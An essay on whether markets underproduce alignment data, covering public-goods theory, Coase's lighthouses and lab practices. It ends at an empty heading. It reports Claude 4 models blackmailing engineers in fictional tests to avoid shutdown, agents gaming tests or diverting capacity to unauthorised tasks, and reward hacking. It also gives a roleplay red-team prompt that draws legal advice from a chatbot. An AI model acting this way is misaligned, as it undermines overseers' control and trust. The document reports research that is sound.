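# Can Markets Supply Alignment Data, or Will They Underproduce It?

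## What is alignment data, and in what sense is it a public good?

Alignment data is data made to train an AI system to behave as intended, or to test whether it does. It includes answers that people write for a model to imitate, records of which of two answers a judge prefers, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks under an automatic grader. The companies that train the most capable models (the labs), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make part of it themselves. Much of the rest comes from data vendors, firms that recruit and manage the people who write and label it.

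Alignment data is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a fairly small contract for preference comparisons at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out a good share of the early batches. Economists have long been troubled by goods with this cost structure. Charging enough to cover production excludes some users the owner could serve at almost no extra cost, while giving the goods away brings in no revenue to pay for making them.

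### The main kinds

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. At this stage it is called a base model, and it can continue a passage but does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them. Developers then train it further in stages known as post-training, where they use most alignment data. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong, in which a travel agency's customer service chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to someone who asked about cancelling a booking. This example will illustrate several kinds of alignment data.

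Demonstrations are prompts paired with good answers. A contractor might take the customer's question about cancellation and write the reply the agency would want, which explains the refund terms and leaves legal questions to lawyers. The model learns to imitate these answers in a step called supervised fine-tuning. According to Lambert, early post-training relied heavily on human-written answers like these, while more of the human effort now goes into writing prompts and very hard tasks.

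Preference data relies on people finding it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. A judge compares answers to the same prompt, often on a five- or eight-point scale. The winning answer doesn't have to be good, only better than the other. Developers usually keep only which answer won, then train a separate reward model to predict these choices. The main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. One of Lambert's examples needs no human judge. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and a poem that follows this rule is marked as better than one that doesn't. Lambert also stresses that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a close relative, which affects how useful one lab's data is to another.

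Red-team data consists of prompts written to make a model misbehave, usually stored with the model's answers and labels. For the travel agency, one record might contain a message in which the customer claims to be rehearsing a courtroom scene and asks the chatbot to play the agency's lawyer. The record would also include the chatbot's bad answer and a note on what was wrong with it. Developers can train on the prompt paired with a proper answer, or they can keep the prompt out of training and use it to test whether the next version also answers badly.

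Some of the same records are used to train classifiers. A classifier is a model, often a small one, that runs alongside the main model and sorts messages into acceptable and unacceptable. It learns from labelled examples. Here those might be several thousand customer messages marked as asking for legal advice or not, including many harmless ones that resemble such requests, so that the classifier does not block everyone who types the word "contract". For more dangerous subjects, the labels would separate ordinary chemistry homework from requests for help with a weapon.

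Rubrics and written principles state the standard explicitly. A rubric is a checklist for grading one kind of answer, and another model often does the grading. For example, a rubric might check that an answer states the refund deadline and doesn't predict what a court would decide. Principles are broader. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document of principles a constitution. It has Claude generate conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers, and can then train later versions of Claude on this material.

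A safety test set is a fixed collection of questions with a scoring rule, which developers keep out of training and run on each new version of a model. A small one could contain three hundred awkward questions about cancellations, scored by how often the chatbot strays into legal advice.

The last kind, the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, is used to train a model by trial and error and is closer to software than to a list of examples. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments. One of their examples is a clone of Excel in which the model must build a table of revenue by region from raw figures. A grader compares the result with a reference solution, and training reinforces the strategies that earned high scores. Labs can also use the same environment as a test, or collect its successful runs as demonstrations.

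Most environments on sale teach coding and office work, so spending on them is a poor measure of spending on alignment. But the boundary between these environments and alignment data is blurred, because an office-work environment with a poorly designed grader teaches a model to cheat, even if its builder didn't intend it to. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking, in which a model games the grader without doing the task, as the most important quality of an environment.

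### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, as with a kilogram of rice. It is excludable if its owner can keep people who do not pay from using it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) builds a theory of growth on this distinction, treating rivalry as purely technological and excludability as dependent on both technology and law. A computer program is nonrival because any number of people can run it, but copyright or encryption can make it excludable. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) extends the idea of nonrivalry to data, using the example of a million labelled images that every firm in the world could train on at once without using them up.

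The two attributes combine to give four types of good. In each cell below, the first example comes from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues), and the second comes from the production of alignment data.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: an oil reserve; an hour of an expert labeller's time | Common-pool good: ocean fish stocks; arguably, a published safety test set |
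| Non-rival | Club good: a satellite network; preference data on a lab's server | Public good: a stable climate; Anthropic's published constitution |

Nearly all the kinds of alignment data described above begin as club goods. Demonstrations, preference data, red-team prompts, classifier sets and rubrics are files, and whoever holds them decides who gets them. Builders of RL environments also control access, selling to one lab exclusively or to several. Few of these files become public. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it; the closest equivalent is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

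Written principles are the easiest kind of alignment data to turn into a public good, because they are short and a lab gains something when readers know what it intends. Red-team and classifier data are the hardest, because attackers can read them too.

Test sets are an unusual case because one developer's use can spoil a test for the rest. Anyone can copy a published test, but once its questions appear in training data, a good score no longer means much. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call this practical rivalry. It puts published test sets near fish stocks, among goods that are rival but hard to keep others from using. Romer thought this category uninteresting, arguing that being able to use a rival good already means being able to keep others from it. Fisheries are the standard counterexample, and published tests may be another.

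Data is less rival than business writing sometimes suggests. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), which presents a method for valuing company data, treats an exclusive licence as rivalrous and notes that a non-exclusive licence may lose value with each further licence the owner grants. Both points are fair as accounting, but in the second case the licence loses value because the buyer's lead over competitors shrinks. The data would still train the tenth buyer's model about as well as the first's. If the data is for training models not to give dangerous advice, society loses little when that lead disappears.

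### One file, two kinds of good

Excludability comes in degrees and is less fixed than the table suggests. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), on the work of the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, argues that it depends on the technology and institutions of the time. For a dataset, the institution that decides who gets access is often a single company.

Claude's constitution went from excludable to non-excludable within a few months. Anthropic first used the text privately, in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of training. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution, which is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are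 the word fragments that models process), under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose without asking. Publication changed who was allowed to use the text, but the text was already non-rival, since a second lab could have trained on it just as well in 2025.

Whether a dataset is a public good therefore depends partly on its owner. Data is non-rival by nature, but the owner chooses, within limits, whether it is also non-excludable. One limit is that a model can reveal its training data, as the Weiss episode shows. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out another, which is that a buyer cannot judge data without examining it, and examining it makes copying possible. The decision to publish is also hard to reverse, because a lab cannot recall the copies others have made.

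The constitution is a favourable example, and we should not expect the same of costlier material. Its licence covers only the constitution itself. As for other material that would help with training and testing, Anthropic says only that it aims to release additional materials in the future.

### The dataset, the know-how and the safety

Arguments about whether alignment data is a public good often go wrong because some people mean the dataset, others mean the knowledge of how to make it, and others mean the safety that results when somebody uses it well.

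Jones and Tonetti distinguish ideas from data. An idea is a set of instructions for making something, while data is an input to production that, like a blueprint, isn't used up. They suspect that data is easier to keep from others, since a company can encrypt a large dataset and monitor access to it, whereas engineers change jobs and take ideas with them. Some of the know-how for producing alignment data is written down. OpenAI released the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, an early model that it trained on human preferences, and any lab can copy them. The judgement needed to run a labelling project is harder to pass on. The founder of one RL environment company told Barber and Denain that experts are not especially hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher at one of the newer labs said that people who can oversee the building of environments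 are not easy to find. As Romer notes, a design can be copied at trivial cost, but training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Skilled project managers are a private good, and labs and vendors bid against each other for them.

A lab could therefore publish a dataset without making outsiders much better able to produce the next one. They will need new preference data fairly soon, because the comparisons become less useful as newer models differ more from the ones that wrote the answers.

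Safety is the most public of the three. If a model refuses to help someone plan an attack, the people who would have been hurt benefit whether or not they have ever paid for AI. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction. But some of the benefits of safety go to the company that deploys the model. The travel agency in Tsoy's example wants a chatbot that avoids legal advice because the agency would be embarrassed if it gave any, so it may pay its model provider for further safety training. Tsoy's analysis covers only such lower-impact errors and sets catastrophic risks aside. There should be some private demand for alignment data that prevents these errors, but far more of the benefit of preventing catastrophes goes to strangers.

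Private data can make the public safer, as when a lab trains a careful model on data it never releases, while a published dataset protects no one until developers train on it. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish safety, the core good, from the tools that provide it, which may be rival or excludable. They also distinguish problems that one breakthrough can solve for everybody from problems in which the weakest participant sets the level of protection. Publishing a good dataset resembles the first kind, since one version may be enough. Preventing misuse often resembles the second, because one careless developer's model can do the damage, and that developer doesn't have to use the dataset.

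### Three ways to fall short

A market can fail to supply alignment data in more than one way, and a single set of costs is enough to show how. Take a dataset that costs $500,000 to make and that four labs could use. (The values that follow are invented for the illustration.)

Suppose an alignment dataset is worth $200,000 to each of four labs and costs more than $200,000 but less than $800,000 to make. The dataset is worth making because its total value exceeds its cost, but no lab will pay for it alone, so it is never made. The same happens when most of the value goes to the public. Tsoy's finding that a model provider may invest too little in safety reflects the same problem, since the provider does not collect the full value of what it provides.

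Now suppose the dataset is worth $600,000 to one lab and $100,000 to each of the other three. The first lab commissions it and keeps it to itself, so the others miss out on $300,000 of benefit that would have cost almost nothing to deliver. Jones and Tonetti attribute such hoarding to the owner's fear that a rival will use the data to take its customers. Contracts also prevent sharing, even when the buyer wants to share. Lambert warns that vendors' default terms often forbid open release, and Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research* compares this to a sandwich shop that sells a customer a sandwich and then decides whether the customer may eat it.

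Finally, if the data is worth $600,000 to each of the four labs, each makes its own, and together they spend $2 million on what one of them could have made for $500,000. Jones and Tonetti saw the same duplication among developers of self-driving cars, where the idea of machine learning is public but each firm gathers its own driving data. Some duplication is useful, because preference data that suits one lab's model may suit another's less well, and two independently written safety tests can catch each other's mistakes. The extra $1.5 million is therefore an upper bound on the waste.

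Some of these failures are easier to see than others. Duplication shows up in spending, and withheld data tends to be mentioned in a technical report, but a dataset that nobody made leaves no record, so any estimate of how many are missing has to rely on theory. The failures also need different remedies. Publication would address withholding and much of the duplication, but it could also mean that fewer datasets get made, because a lab that expects to have to give its next dataset away may decide not to commission it. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) cites Krämer and Shekhar for the point that data sharing can spur innovation through competition but can also weaken an established firm's reason to innovate once it loses exclusivity.

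## What does public goods theory predict?

To judge whether a society has enough of a public good, economists add up what a little more of it would be worth to everyone who benefits. Paul Samuelson put the rule in mathematical form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), and later traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. For a rival good such as rice, it is enough that one household values another kilogram above its cost. Data is non-rival, so the benefits of one more preference comparison to different labs add up. Production should continue until

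MB₁(n) + MB₂(n) + … = MC(n)

where n is the amount of data, MB₁ is the benefit that the first beneficiary gets from one more data point, and MC is the cost of producing it. The sum includes people who never see the data but are safer because a lab used it. For a good that comes in one piece, such as a radio station, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a simpler test: the good is worth making if the most that its users would jointly give up for it exceeds its cost.

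### The voluntary shortfall

A lab that decides for itself how much data to buy has no reason to count the benefit to anyone else. A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose N identical labs share all their alignment data, each data point costs c, and each lab loses b/n^β to accidents when the shared pool holds n data points. The exponent β measures how quickly these losses fall as the pool grows. At β = 0.5, each doubling of the pool cuts them by about 29%.

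A lab considering one more data point compares c with its own saving, βb/n^(1+β). It stops buying when the two are equal, so

voluntary supply = (βb/c)^(1/(1+β))

The saving to all the labs together is N times as large. Putting Nb in place of b gives

efficient supply = (Nβb/c)^(1/(1+β))

The efficient amount is therefore N^(1/(1+β)) times the voluntary amount. With five labs and β = 0.5, the ratio is about 2.9. If accidents also hurt the public, so that society's total stake is ten times the labs' combined stake, 50 replaces 5 in the formula and the ratio rises to about 13.6.

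Voluntary supply does not depend on N, the number of labs. If a sixth lab joined, the others would together buy less data by whatever amount it contributed, so the total would stay the same. The efficient amount would rise because one more lab would benefit from the data, widening the gap between efficient and voluntary supply.

These multiples overstate the effect on accident losses, because the first data points prevent the most accidents. When the efficient amount of data is 2.9 times what the labs have, their accident losses are only about 1.7 times the efficient level. Including the public's stake raises these figures to 13.6 and 3.7.

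The assumption that labs are identical also matters. Suppose one lab stands to lose eight times as much as each of the other four. It will buy four times as much data as before, the others will add nothing, and the efficient amount for the five labs is only about 1.3 times what it buys. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, which might provide AI safety for their own reasons and protect other countries in the process. A dominant lab could do the same for its competitors. It would still buy too little for the public. If society's stake is ten times the labs' combined stake, the efficient amount is about six times what the dominant lab buys.

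People are also less selfish than the model assumes, at least in laboratories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical experiment in which ten students receive €10 each and decide privately how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all ten put in everything, each ends up with €20, but a student who keeps the €10 while the other nine contribute everything ends up with €28. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing. Actual contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of the total that would be best for the group, although they decline when the group plays repeatedly. They rise when players talk face to face. There are few frontier labs, and their staff can talk to each other, which ought to help. But a company has to justify its gifts to investors, so the selfish prediction is probably more accurate for labs than for students.

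### A $30 million dataset

Excludability changes the prediction. A dataset might cost $30 million to make and be worth $10 million to each of five labs. Its use would also protect people outside the labs, a benefit worth $40 million. The total benefit would be $90 million, so the dataset is worth making, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose $20 million.

The five labs could split the cost at $6 million each and all come out ahead. But each would do better still if the other four bought the data without it. Those four would pay $7.5 million each, which is still less than the $10 million the data is worth to each of them, and the fifth would get the same benefit for free. If several labs hold out to be the one that doesn't pay, they may never reach a deal.

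Now suppose a vendor makes the dataset and can withhold it from any lab that doesn't pay. All five labs will buy at any price between $6 million and $10 million, and their payments will cover the vendor's costs without a subsidy. The outsiders get their $40 million of protection without paying.

But if the dataset is worth only $4 million to each lab, excluding labs that don't pay is not enough to get it made. The total benefit is now $60 million, still twice the $30 million cost, but the labs are the only customers and the vendor can collect at most $20 million from them. No private firm will make this dataset, however well it can protect the file. Exclusion stops the labs from free riding on each other, but outsiders still benefit without paying because the vendor can't withhold the added safety from them.

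Whether a market supplies a given kind of alignment data therefore depends at least as much on who benefits from it as on how easily people can copy it.

### Appropriability

Appropriability is the share of a good's social value that its producer can collect. A private seller will go ahead only if that share, multiplied by the total value, covers the cost. If each lab gains $10 million, the vendor can collect up to $50 million of the $90 million total, or 56%, and needs only a third of the total to break even. If each lab gains $4 million, the vendor can collect up to a third of the total but needs half.

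Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the classic account of why this share tends to be low for knowledge. Arrow expected a free-enterprise economy to invest too little in research because research is risky, its producers can capture only part of its value, and information has increasing returns in use. The returns increase because a firm pays for information once and can then apply it on any scale.

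The risk that a project will fail is hard to pass to somebody else. If an insurer covered the loss, the researchers would have less reason to make the project succeed. Arrow thought large corporations could partly insure themselves by running many small projects at once. This fits a big lab buying routine data better than a small vendor building a test for a danger that may never appear.

Arrow illustrated how hard it is to capture the value of information with the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose benefits from the tests, and so does an inventor who is prompted to examine related metals. A patent system that charged all of them their share would be unworkable. Buyers also struggle to value information before they have seen it. These problems are worst for basic research, because it is used only in further research,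 which makes its value even harder to predict and charge for. The closest equivalent in alignment is data that researchers make to find out whether a training method works at all. The answer could help every later project, including those of competitors.

Better property rights would not solve the problem, because charging for information still shuts out some potential users. Arrow concluded that an ideal allocation would need funding from government or another body not guided by profit and loss. He conceded that such a body would find it hard to decide how much to spend and to make sure the money was well used.

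Datasets are probably easier to guard than ideas, so Arrow's argument about leakage applies more to methods of making alignment data than to the data. His argument about uncompensated benefits applies to both.

### Charging different prices

Demsetz (1970), in *The Private Production of Public Goods*, argued that private firms can supply a public good efficiently if they can exclude people who do not pay. Clemson Economics' *The Optimal Supply of Public Goods* (2000), a set of lecture notes, explains the argument with an analogy to cattle. A steer provides both meat and a hide, so the rancher can collect from both the butcher and the tanner, and neither has to cover the full cost of raising it. Similarly, a vendor can sell one dataset to five labs. If vendors compete, they will keep making datasets until the combined amount that buyers would pay for the next one just covers its cost. This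 satisfies Samuelson's condition, provided that everyone who benefits is a buyer.

In Demsetz's model, buyers who value the good less pay less, so the charges raise money without turning anyone away. This avoids the common objection that any charge is wasteful when another copy costs nothing.

With a single price, the outcome can be much worse. Suppose the labs' total benefit from the $30 million dataset is still $50 million, but the individual benefits are $26 million, $12 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million. An equal share of the cost is $6 million, which is more than the data is worth to the two smallest beneficiaries, so they drop out. The remaining three would have to pay $10 million each, so the third drops out. The remaining two would have to pay $15 million each, so the second drops out. The last lab will not pay $30 million for something worth $26 million to it. No other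 single price covers the cost either. A vendor could break even by charging every lab 60% of what the data is worth to it, but it would need to know those values, and the labs have good reason to understate them.

Clemson Economics gives film pricing as an example of a working compromise. Studios charge the most at first-run cinemas, then less for later viewings, and finally let people watch on broadcast television. The delay separates keen customers from patient ones without anyone having to say what a film is worth to them. The separation is imperfect because some people love films but will still wait. With alignment data, a dataset may also lose much of its usefulness during the delay.

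### What the lighthouses showed

Lighthouses are the best-known test of public goods theory against history. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build one for private gain, because the owner could not make passing ships pay. Samuelson used the same example in his textbook and added that even if the owner could charge every ship, doing so would be wasteful, since a toll might keep away ships that cost nothing to serve.

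Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, examined how Britain had paid for its lighthouses. Trinity House, which was officially responsible for navigation marks, built no lighthouses between 1610 and 1675, while private individuals built at least ten. They obtained patents from the Crown that allowed them to charge tolls, which agents collected when ships came into port. Private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses standing in England and Wales in 1820. Some were very profitable, and the owners of the Skerries lighthouse received £445,000 when Parliament decided to bring all the lights under Trinity House.

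Critics have since disputed how private these lighthouses were. Klein's *Was Coase Right About the Lighthouse?* (2006) argues that Coase showed only that user fees can pay for a public good, and that these fees were compulsory levies enforced by the government. Klein draws on Bertrand's *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing* (2006), which found that private builders needed official authorisation and that customs officers or Trinity House employees collected the dues. Candela and Geloso's *The lightship in economics* (2018) blames the government for the lack of private lights. According to the Cato Institute, it found that a private lightship (an anchored vessel carrying a light) at the Nore had made a profit without government help in collecting payment, and that the public lighthouse authority opposed such ventures and crowded them out.

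A later study by the historian Theresa Levitt best explains which lights the market could support. *An Update Concerning the Economics of Lighthouses* (Conversable Economist, 2020) summarises the study. The early private lights burned candles or coal and were visible for no more than about five miles. They were mainly useful near harbours, where the ships they guided would soon dock and could be charged. In the 1820s the French government began installing Fresnel lenses, which made lights visible as far as the horizon, and planned a network covering the whole coast. Many ships that used these lights never stopped nearby. No private owner in Britain invested in the new lenses, and the English lights improved only after the state took a larger role.

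Data that prevents errors by a travel agency's chatbot resembles the harbour lights, because the agency is already a paying customer. Data that stops a model from helping to build a weapon is more like the coastal lights, because it mostly protects people the lab cannot charge. Coase found a similar gap in the British system, where foreign ships that used the lights without calling at a British port paid nothing. He did not think the gap mattered much for lighthouses, but it would matter a great deal for data that mainly protects people who are not the lab's customers.

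### When labs spend too much

The theory allows for overspending. The formula for voluntary supply assumed that labs share their data, but competitors may prefer to keep it private. The table compares three arrangements for five labs, using the earlier model with β = 0.5, a cost of $10 per data point and b = $20 million. The comparison excludes harm to the public.

| Arrangement | Data points available to each lab | Spending on data, all labs | Accident losses, all labs | Total cost |
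|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab makes and keeps its own data | 10,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Labs share, but each decides how much to buy | 10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Labs share the efficient amount | 29,200 | $292,000 | $585,000 | $877,000 |

When labs keep their data to themselves, together they spend about 70% more than the efficient total, yet each has only a third of the efficient amount to train on. High spending on alignment data therefore doesn't show that supply is adequate. If the five collections differed, releasing them all would help, because each lab could then train on 50,000 data points. Total cost would fall to about $947,000, which is still slightly above the minimum because the labs would have bought more data than they needed.

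Arrow saw a case for some duplication, because early in a line of research nobody knows which approach will work. It makes sense to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results arrive. He also wanted information to flow freely between the projects, which competing labs are reluctant to allow.

Competition can also make data worth more to its buyer than to society. Suppose a lab spends $8 million on data that makes its chatbot slightly more pleasant to use, and earns an extra $10 million in profit before paying for the data. If the improvement is worth only $3 million to users, and the other $7 million is profit that competitors lose, the lab gains from the purchase but society is $5 million worse off. Such overinvestment is most likely for qualities that customers notice when they choose between models. We should expect little of it in preventing rare catastrophes,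 because customers cannot easily tell which model is less likely to cause one.

### The best dataset and the least careful lab

So far, the amount of a public good has been the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods work differently. If each household on a low-lying island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how much protection everyone gets, so flood protection is a weakest-link good. Missile defence is a best-shot good, because if several batteries fire at an incoming missile, one hit is enough to protect the whole city.

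The value of preference data mostly grows with the total amount collected, but some other alignment data comes close to being a best-shot good, whose value depends on the best single contribution. If one lab has written an excellent rubric for a task, other labs do not need to write mediocre ones for the same task. The efficient approach is to concentrate funding on the most capable producer and share the result. Left to themselves, labs may each wait for another to produce the data, or several may pay for similar versions.

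Using the data can be closer to a weakest-link good, since an attacker who wants help with a weapon can try several models and use whichever one complies. Free riding is less tempting here because a lab cannot rely on the others to make up for its carelessness. The problem is a lab that cannot afford protection or gains little from it. If four labs are careful and a fifth is not, a modest improvement at the fifth helps everyone more than further spending by the other four.

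The analogy has limits. An ordinary chatbot error mostly hurts the company that deployed the chatbot and its customers, whatever other labs do. Even for misuse, a weak model with poor protections may be less dangerous than a capable one with fairly good protections.

A published dataset can strengthen the weakest link by making protection cheaper, but only if the careless lab uses it. Suppose the data is worth $4 million to that lab and costs $1 million to adapt to its model. The lab would use the data if it were free but would refuse to pay a $6 million share of the production cost. If adapting the data cost $5 million instead, perhaps because it would make the product slower or less popular, the lab would not use it even for free. Producing more data would not help in that case, because the lab would still have no reason to use it.

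### AI safety as a global public good

In a 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist and colleagues extend this framework to AI safety as a whole. Besides the usual free riding among companies and countries, they see a prisoner's dilemma between rival states, in which each holds back on safety for fear that the other will invest in offensive capabilities instead.

They argue that different parts of the problem need different remedies. Safety assessment standards need broad participation, as the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals did, because developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest-link goods, so every country that develops or deploys AI needs them. Breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified, are best-shot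 goods, so they justify concentrating resources.

The paper also warns that calling safety a shared global responsibility could make the leading labs and states less accountable for their own systems, and that expecting results to be shared could discourage private research. It argues by analogy with climate, health and nuclear safety, and proposes a research agenda without estimating the size of any shortfall.

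Its most useful point for alignment data is that safety work overlaps with capability work to different degrees. Some safety work, such as building tools that detect harmful content and tests of safety properties, is fairly easy to separate from work that makes models more capable. Other work, such as improving reliability, makes the product better as well as safer. Public goods theory suggests a different problem for each kind. Labs have a commercial reason both to pay for data that improves reliability and to keep it from competitors. They lose less by sharing a test for a rare danger, but they also have less reason to pay for one.

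## Which alignment data do labs make for themselves, and what do they release?

Labs pay for alignment data partly because customers want a model that follows instructions and won't embarrass them. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, made this case in early 2025 in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. Nearly all leading developers train on human or AI preferences, whatever they think about long-term risks, because a model without that training can't compete. Researchers first developed this training to make models less toxic and dangerous, and companies adopted it widely because it also made models better at conversation and at many tasks.

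AE Studio compares alignment to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 today. The comparison is limited because customers can't easily see how well a model avoids rare dangers. AE Studio also asks for government support for neglected alignment research. That support would be unnecessary if customers paid for all of the research. One reader replied that companies might claim such subsidies for ordinary capability work, and asked whether a government could tell the difference.

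### How much clients will pay for

Tsoy models a provider that sells access to a model to m competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first collects n data points for safety training, then bargains with each client over the fee. Each client decides how many data points, k, to add from its own business. Finally, the clients compete for customers. For each unit a client sells, accidents cost it

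b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where b sets the size of the losses and β, as before, how quickly they fall. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to a client's particular business. At ρ = 0.5, 2,500 of the provider's data points do the work of 50 of the client's own.

A client adds data until the next point costs as much as it saves. If each point costs λ, and A measures how strongly the client's profit responds to its costs, the client wants its total, k + n^ρ, to reach

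k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Each client adds whatever it still needs to reach its target after using the provider's data. With a target of 100 and ρ = 0.5, each client adds 50 if the provider supplies 2,500 points, and nothing if the provider supplies 10,000. Up to that level, the provider's data saves clients the expense of reaching 100 by themselves but doesn't make any chatbot safer.

These savings grow with the number of clients. Suppose there are ten, and a data point costs a client $10 but the provider only $1. Industry profit is then highest when the provider supplies 2,500 points, which cost it $2,500 and save the clients $5,000. But the provider has to bargain for its share of the savings. If it can collect half the savings through a flat subscription, it will stop at 625 points, because beyond that another dollar spent on data brings in less than a dollar in fees. Tsoy finds that the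 provider invests even less if it charges by the token.

The clients would be better off paying the provider jointly for more data, but each negotiates alone. In this example the shortfall wastes money without reducing safety, because every client tops up to 100. The shortfall can reduce safety when the provider supplies more than the clients would aim for, because then no client adds the missing data.

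Competition pushes the clients to spend more, because an agency with lower accident costs can expand and take customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. Tsoy uses a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's. With ten firms, a value of 0.5 on that scale and β = 0.5, each client aims for about 2.5 times as much data as would maximise industry profit.

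Consumers also benefit when firms' costs fall, and counting their gains as buyers raises the best target in this example to about 96. That figure still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so what looks like a large excess could be a shortfall.

The model therefore supports a fairly optimistic view of everyday errors. It assumes that clients bear the cost of accidents, although Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is liable. It also assumes that clients are identical and that the number of accidents falls smoothly as data accumulates, and it leaves out catastrophic risk.

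### When other firms bear the cost

An AI agent can also harm firms that didn't buy or deploy it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software its owner wanted. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. As agents divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of every firm's output becomes more likely.

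Prices restrain the agents indirectly. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. The remaining useful work becomes more profitable, so an agent that gives some weight to profit has more reason to do it. The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint because the loss would reduce profits but not the agent's score. With one set of parameters, the economy can settle at about 3% or about 87% diversion. Agents that expect heavy diversion also expect useful work to earn less, so they divert more themselves.

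Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that stop an agent getting credit for code that doesn't do its job. Pinter finds that they don't always buy too little of it, even though other firms benefit too. When all firms verify more, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. If firms keep the same AI capacity, extra verification can therefore raise or lower welfare. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, because the common risk falls while useful output stays about the same.

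To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameters, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year. The shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. This is weak evidence of safety, because the low diversion comes mostly from the language models' assumptions. In two of the 36 scenarios they supplied, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%.

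A firm therefore has a direct reason to buy tests that catch an agent wasting the firm's computing budget, but less reason to buy tests for behaviour that mainly damages other companies' systems.

### Staff, users and models

The data that labs don't buy from vendors comes from their own staff, users and models. Staff write the principles and labelling instructions, design the tests and decide which failures need new data. Users supply ratings and conversations, which resemble the clients' data in Tsoy's model because they closely match the work the product has to do. A competitor without those users can't easily collect the same material, and privacy makes it hard for the lab to publish it.

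Models produce a growing share of labs' alignment data. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, an influential method for producing such data. A model answered provocative prompts, criticised each answer against a written principle and revised it, and Anthropic trained the model on the revisions. The model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fitted the principles. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, though people still supplied the preferences for helpfulness. Anthropic has used such techniques to train Claude models since 2023.

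*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent practice at Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The team traced this largely to a gap in the safety training data, which was mostly ordinary chat, while the tests gave the models tools and left them to act on their own.

The team first generated scenarios resembling the tests. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which it also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The team then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and 3 million tokens of these worked as well as the 85 million.

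Claude wrote most of this smaller dataset. The team divided Claude's constitution into sections and generated scenarios from them. Claude drafted the user's message, reviewed it and wrote an answer. It then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the team skipped this rewrite, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers used synthetic conversations to train traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a comparison model trained with the same computing power. Even when the trait data covered only health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking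 in other areas.

The health result matters for the economics because OpenAI already trains on health data to serve its users. Data a lab collects to improve a product may also make its model behave better in areas where no customer is paying for safety. We should not count on this spillover for every danger, because the evaluations cover a limited set of failures and nine of the 53 showed no improvement over the comparison model.

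### What AI feedback does to cost

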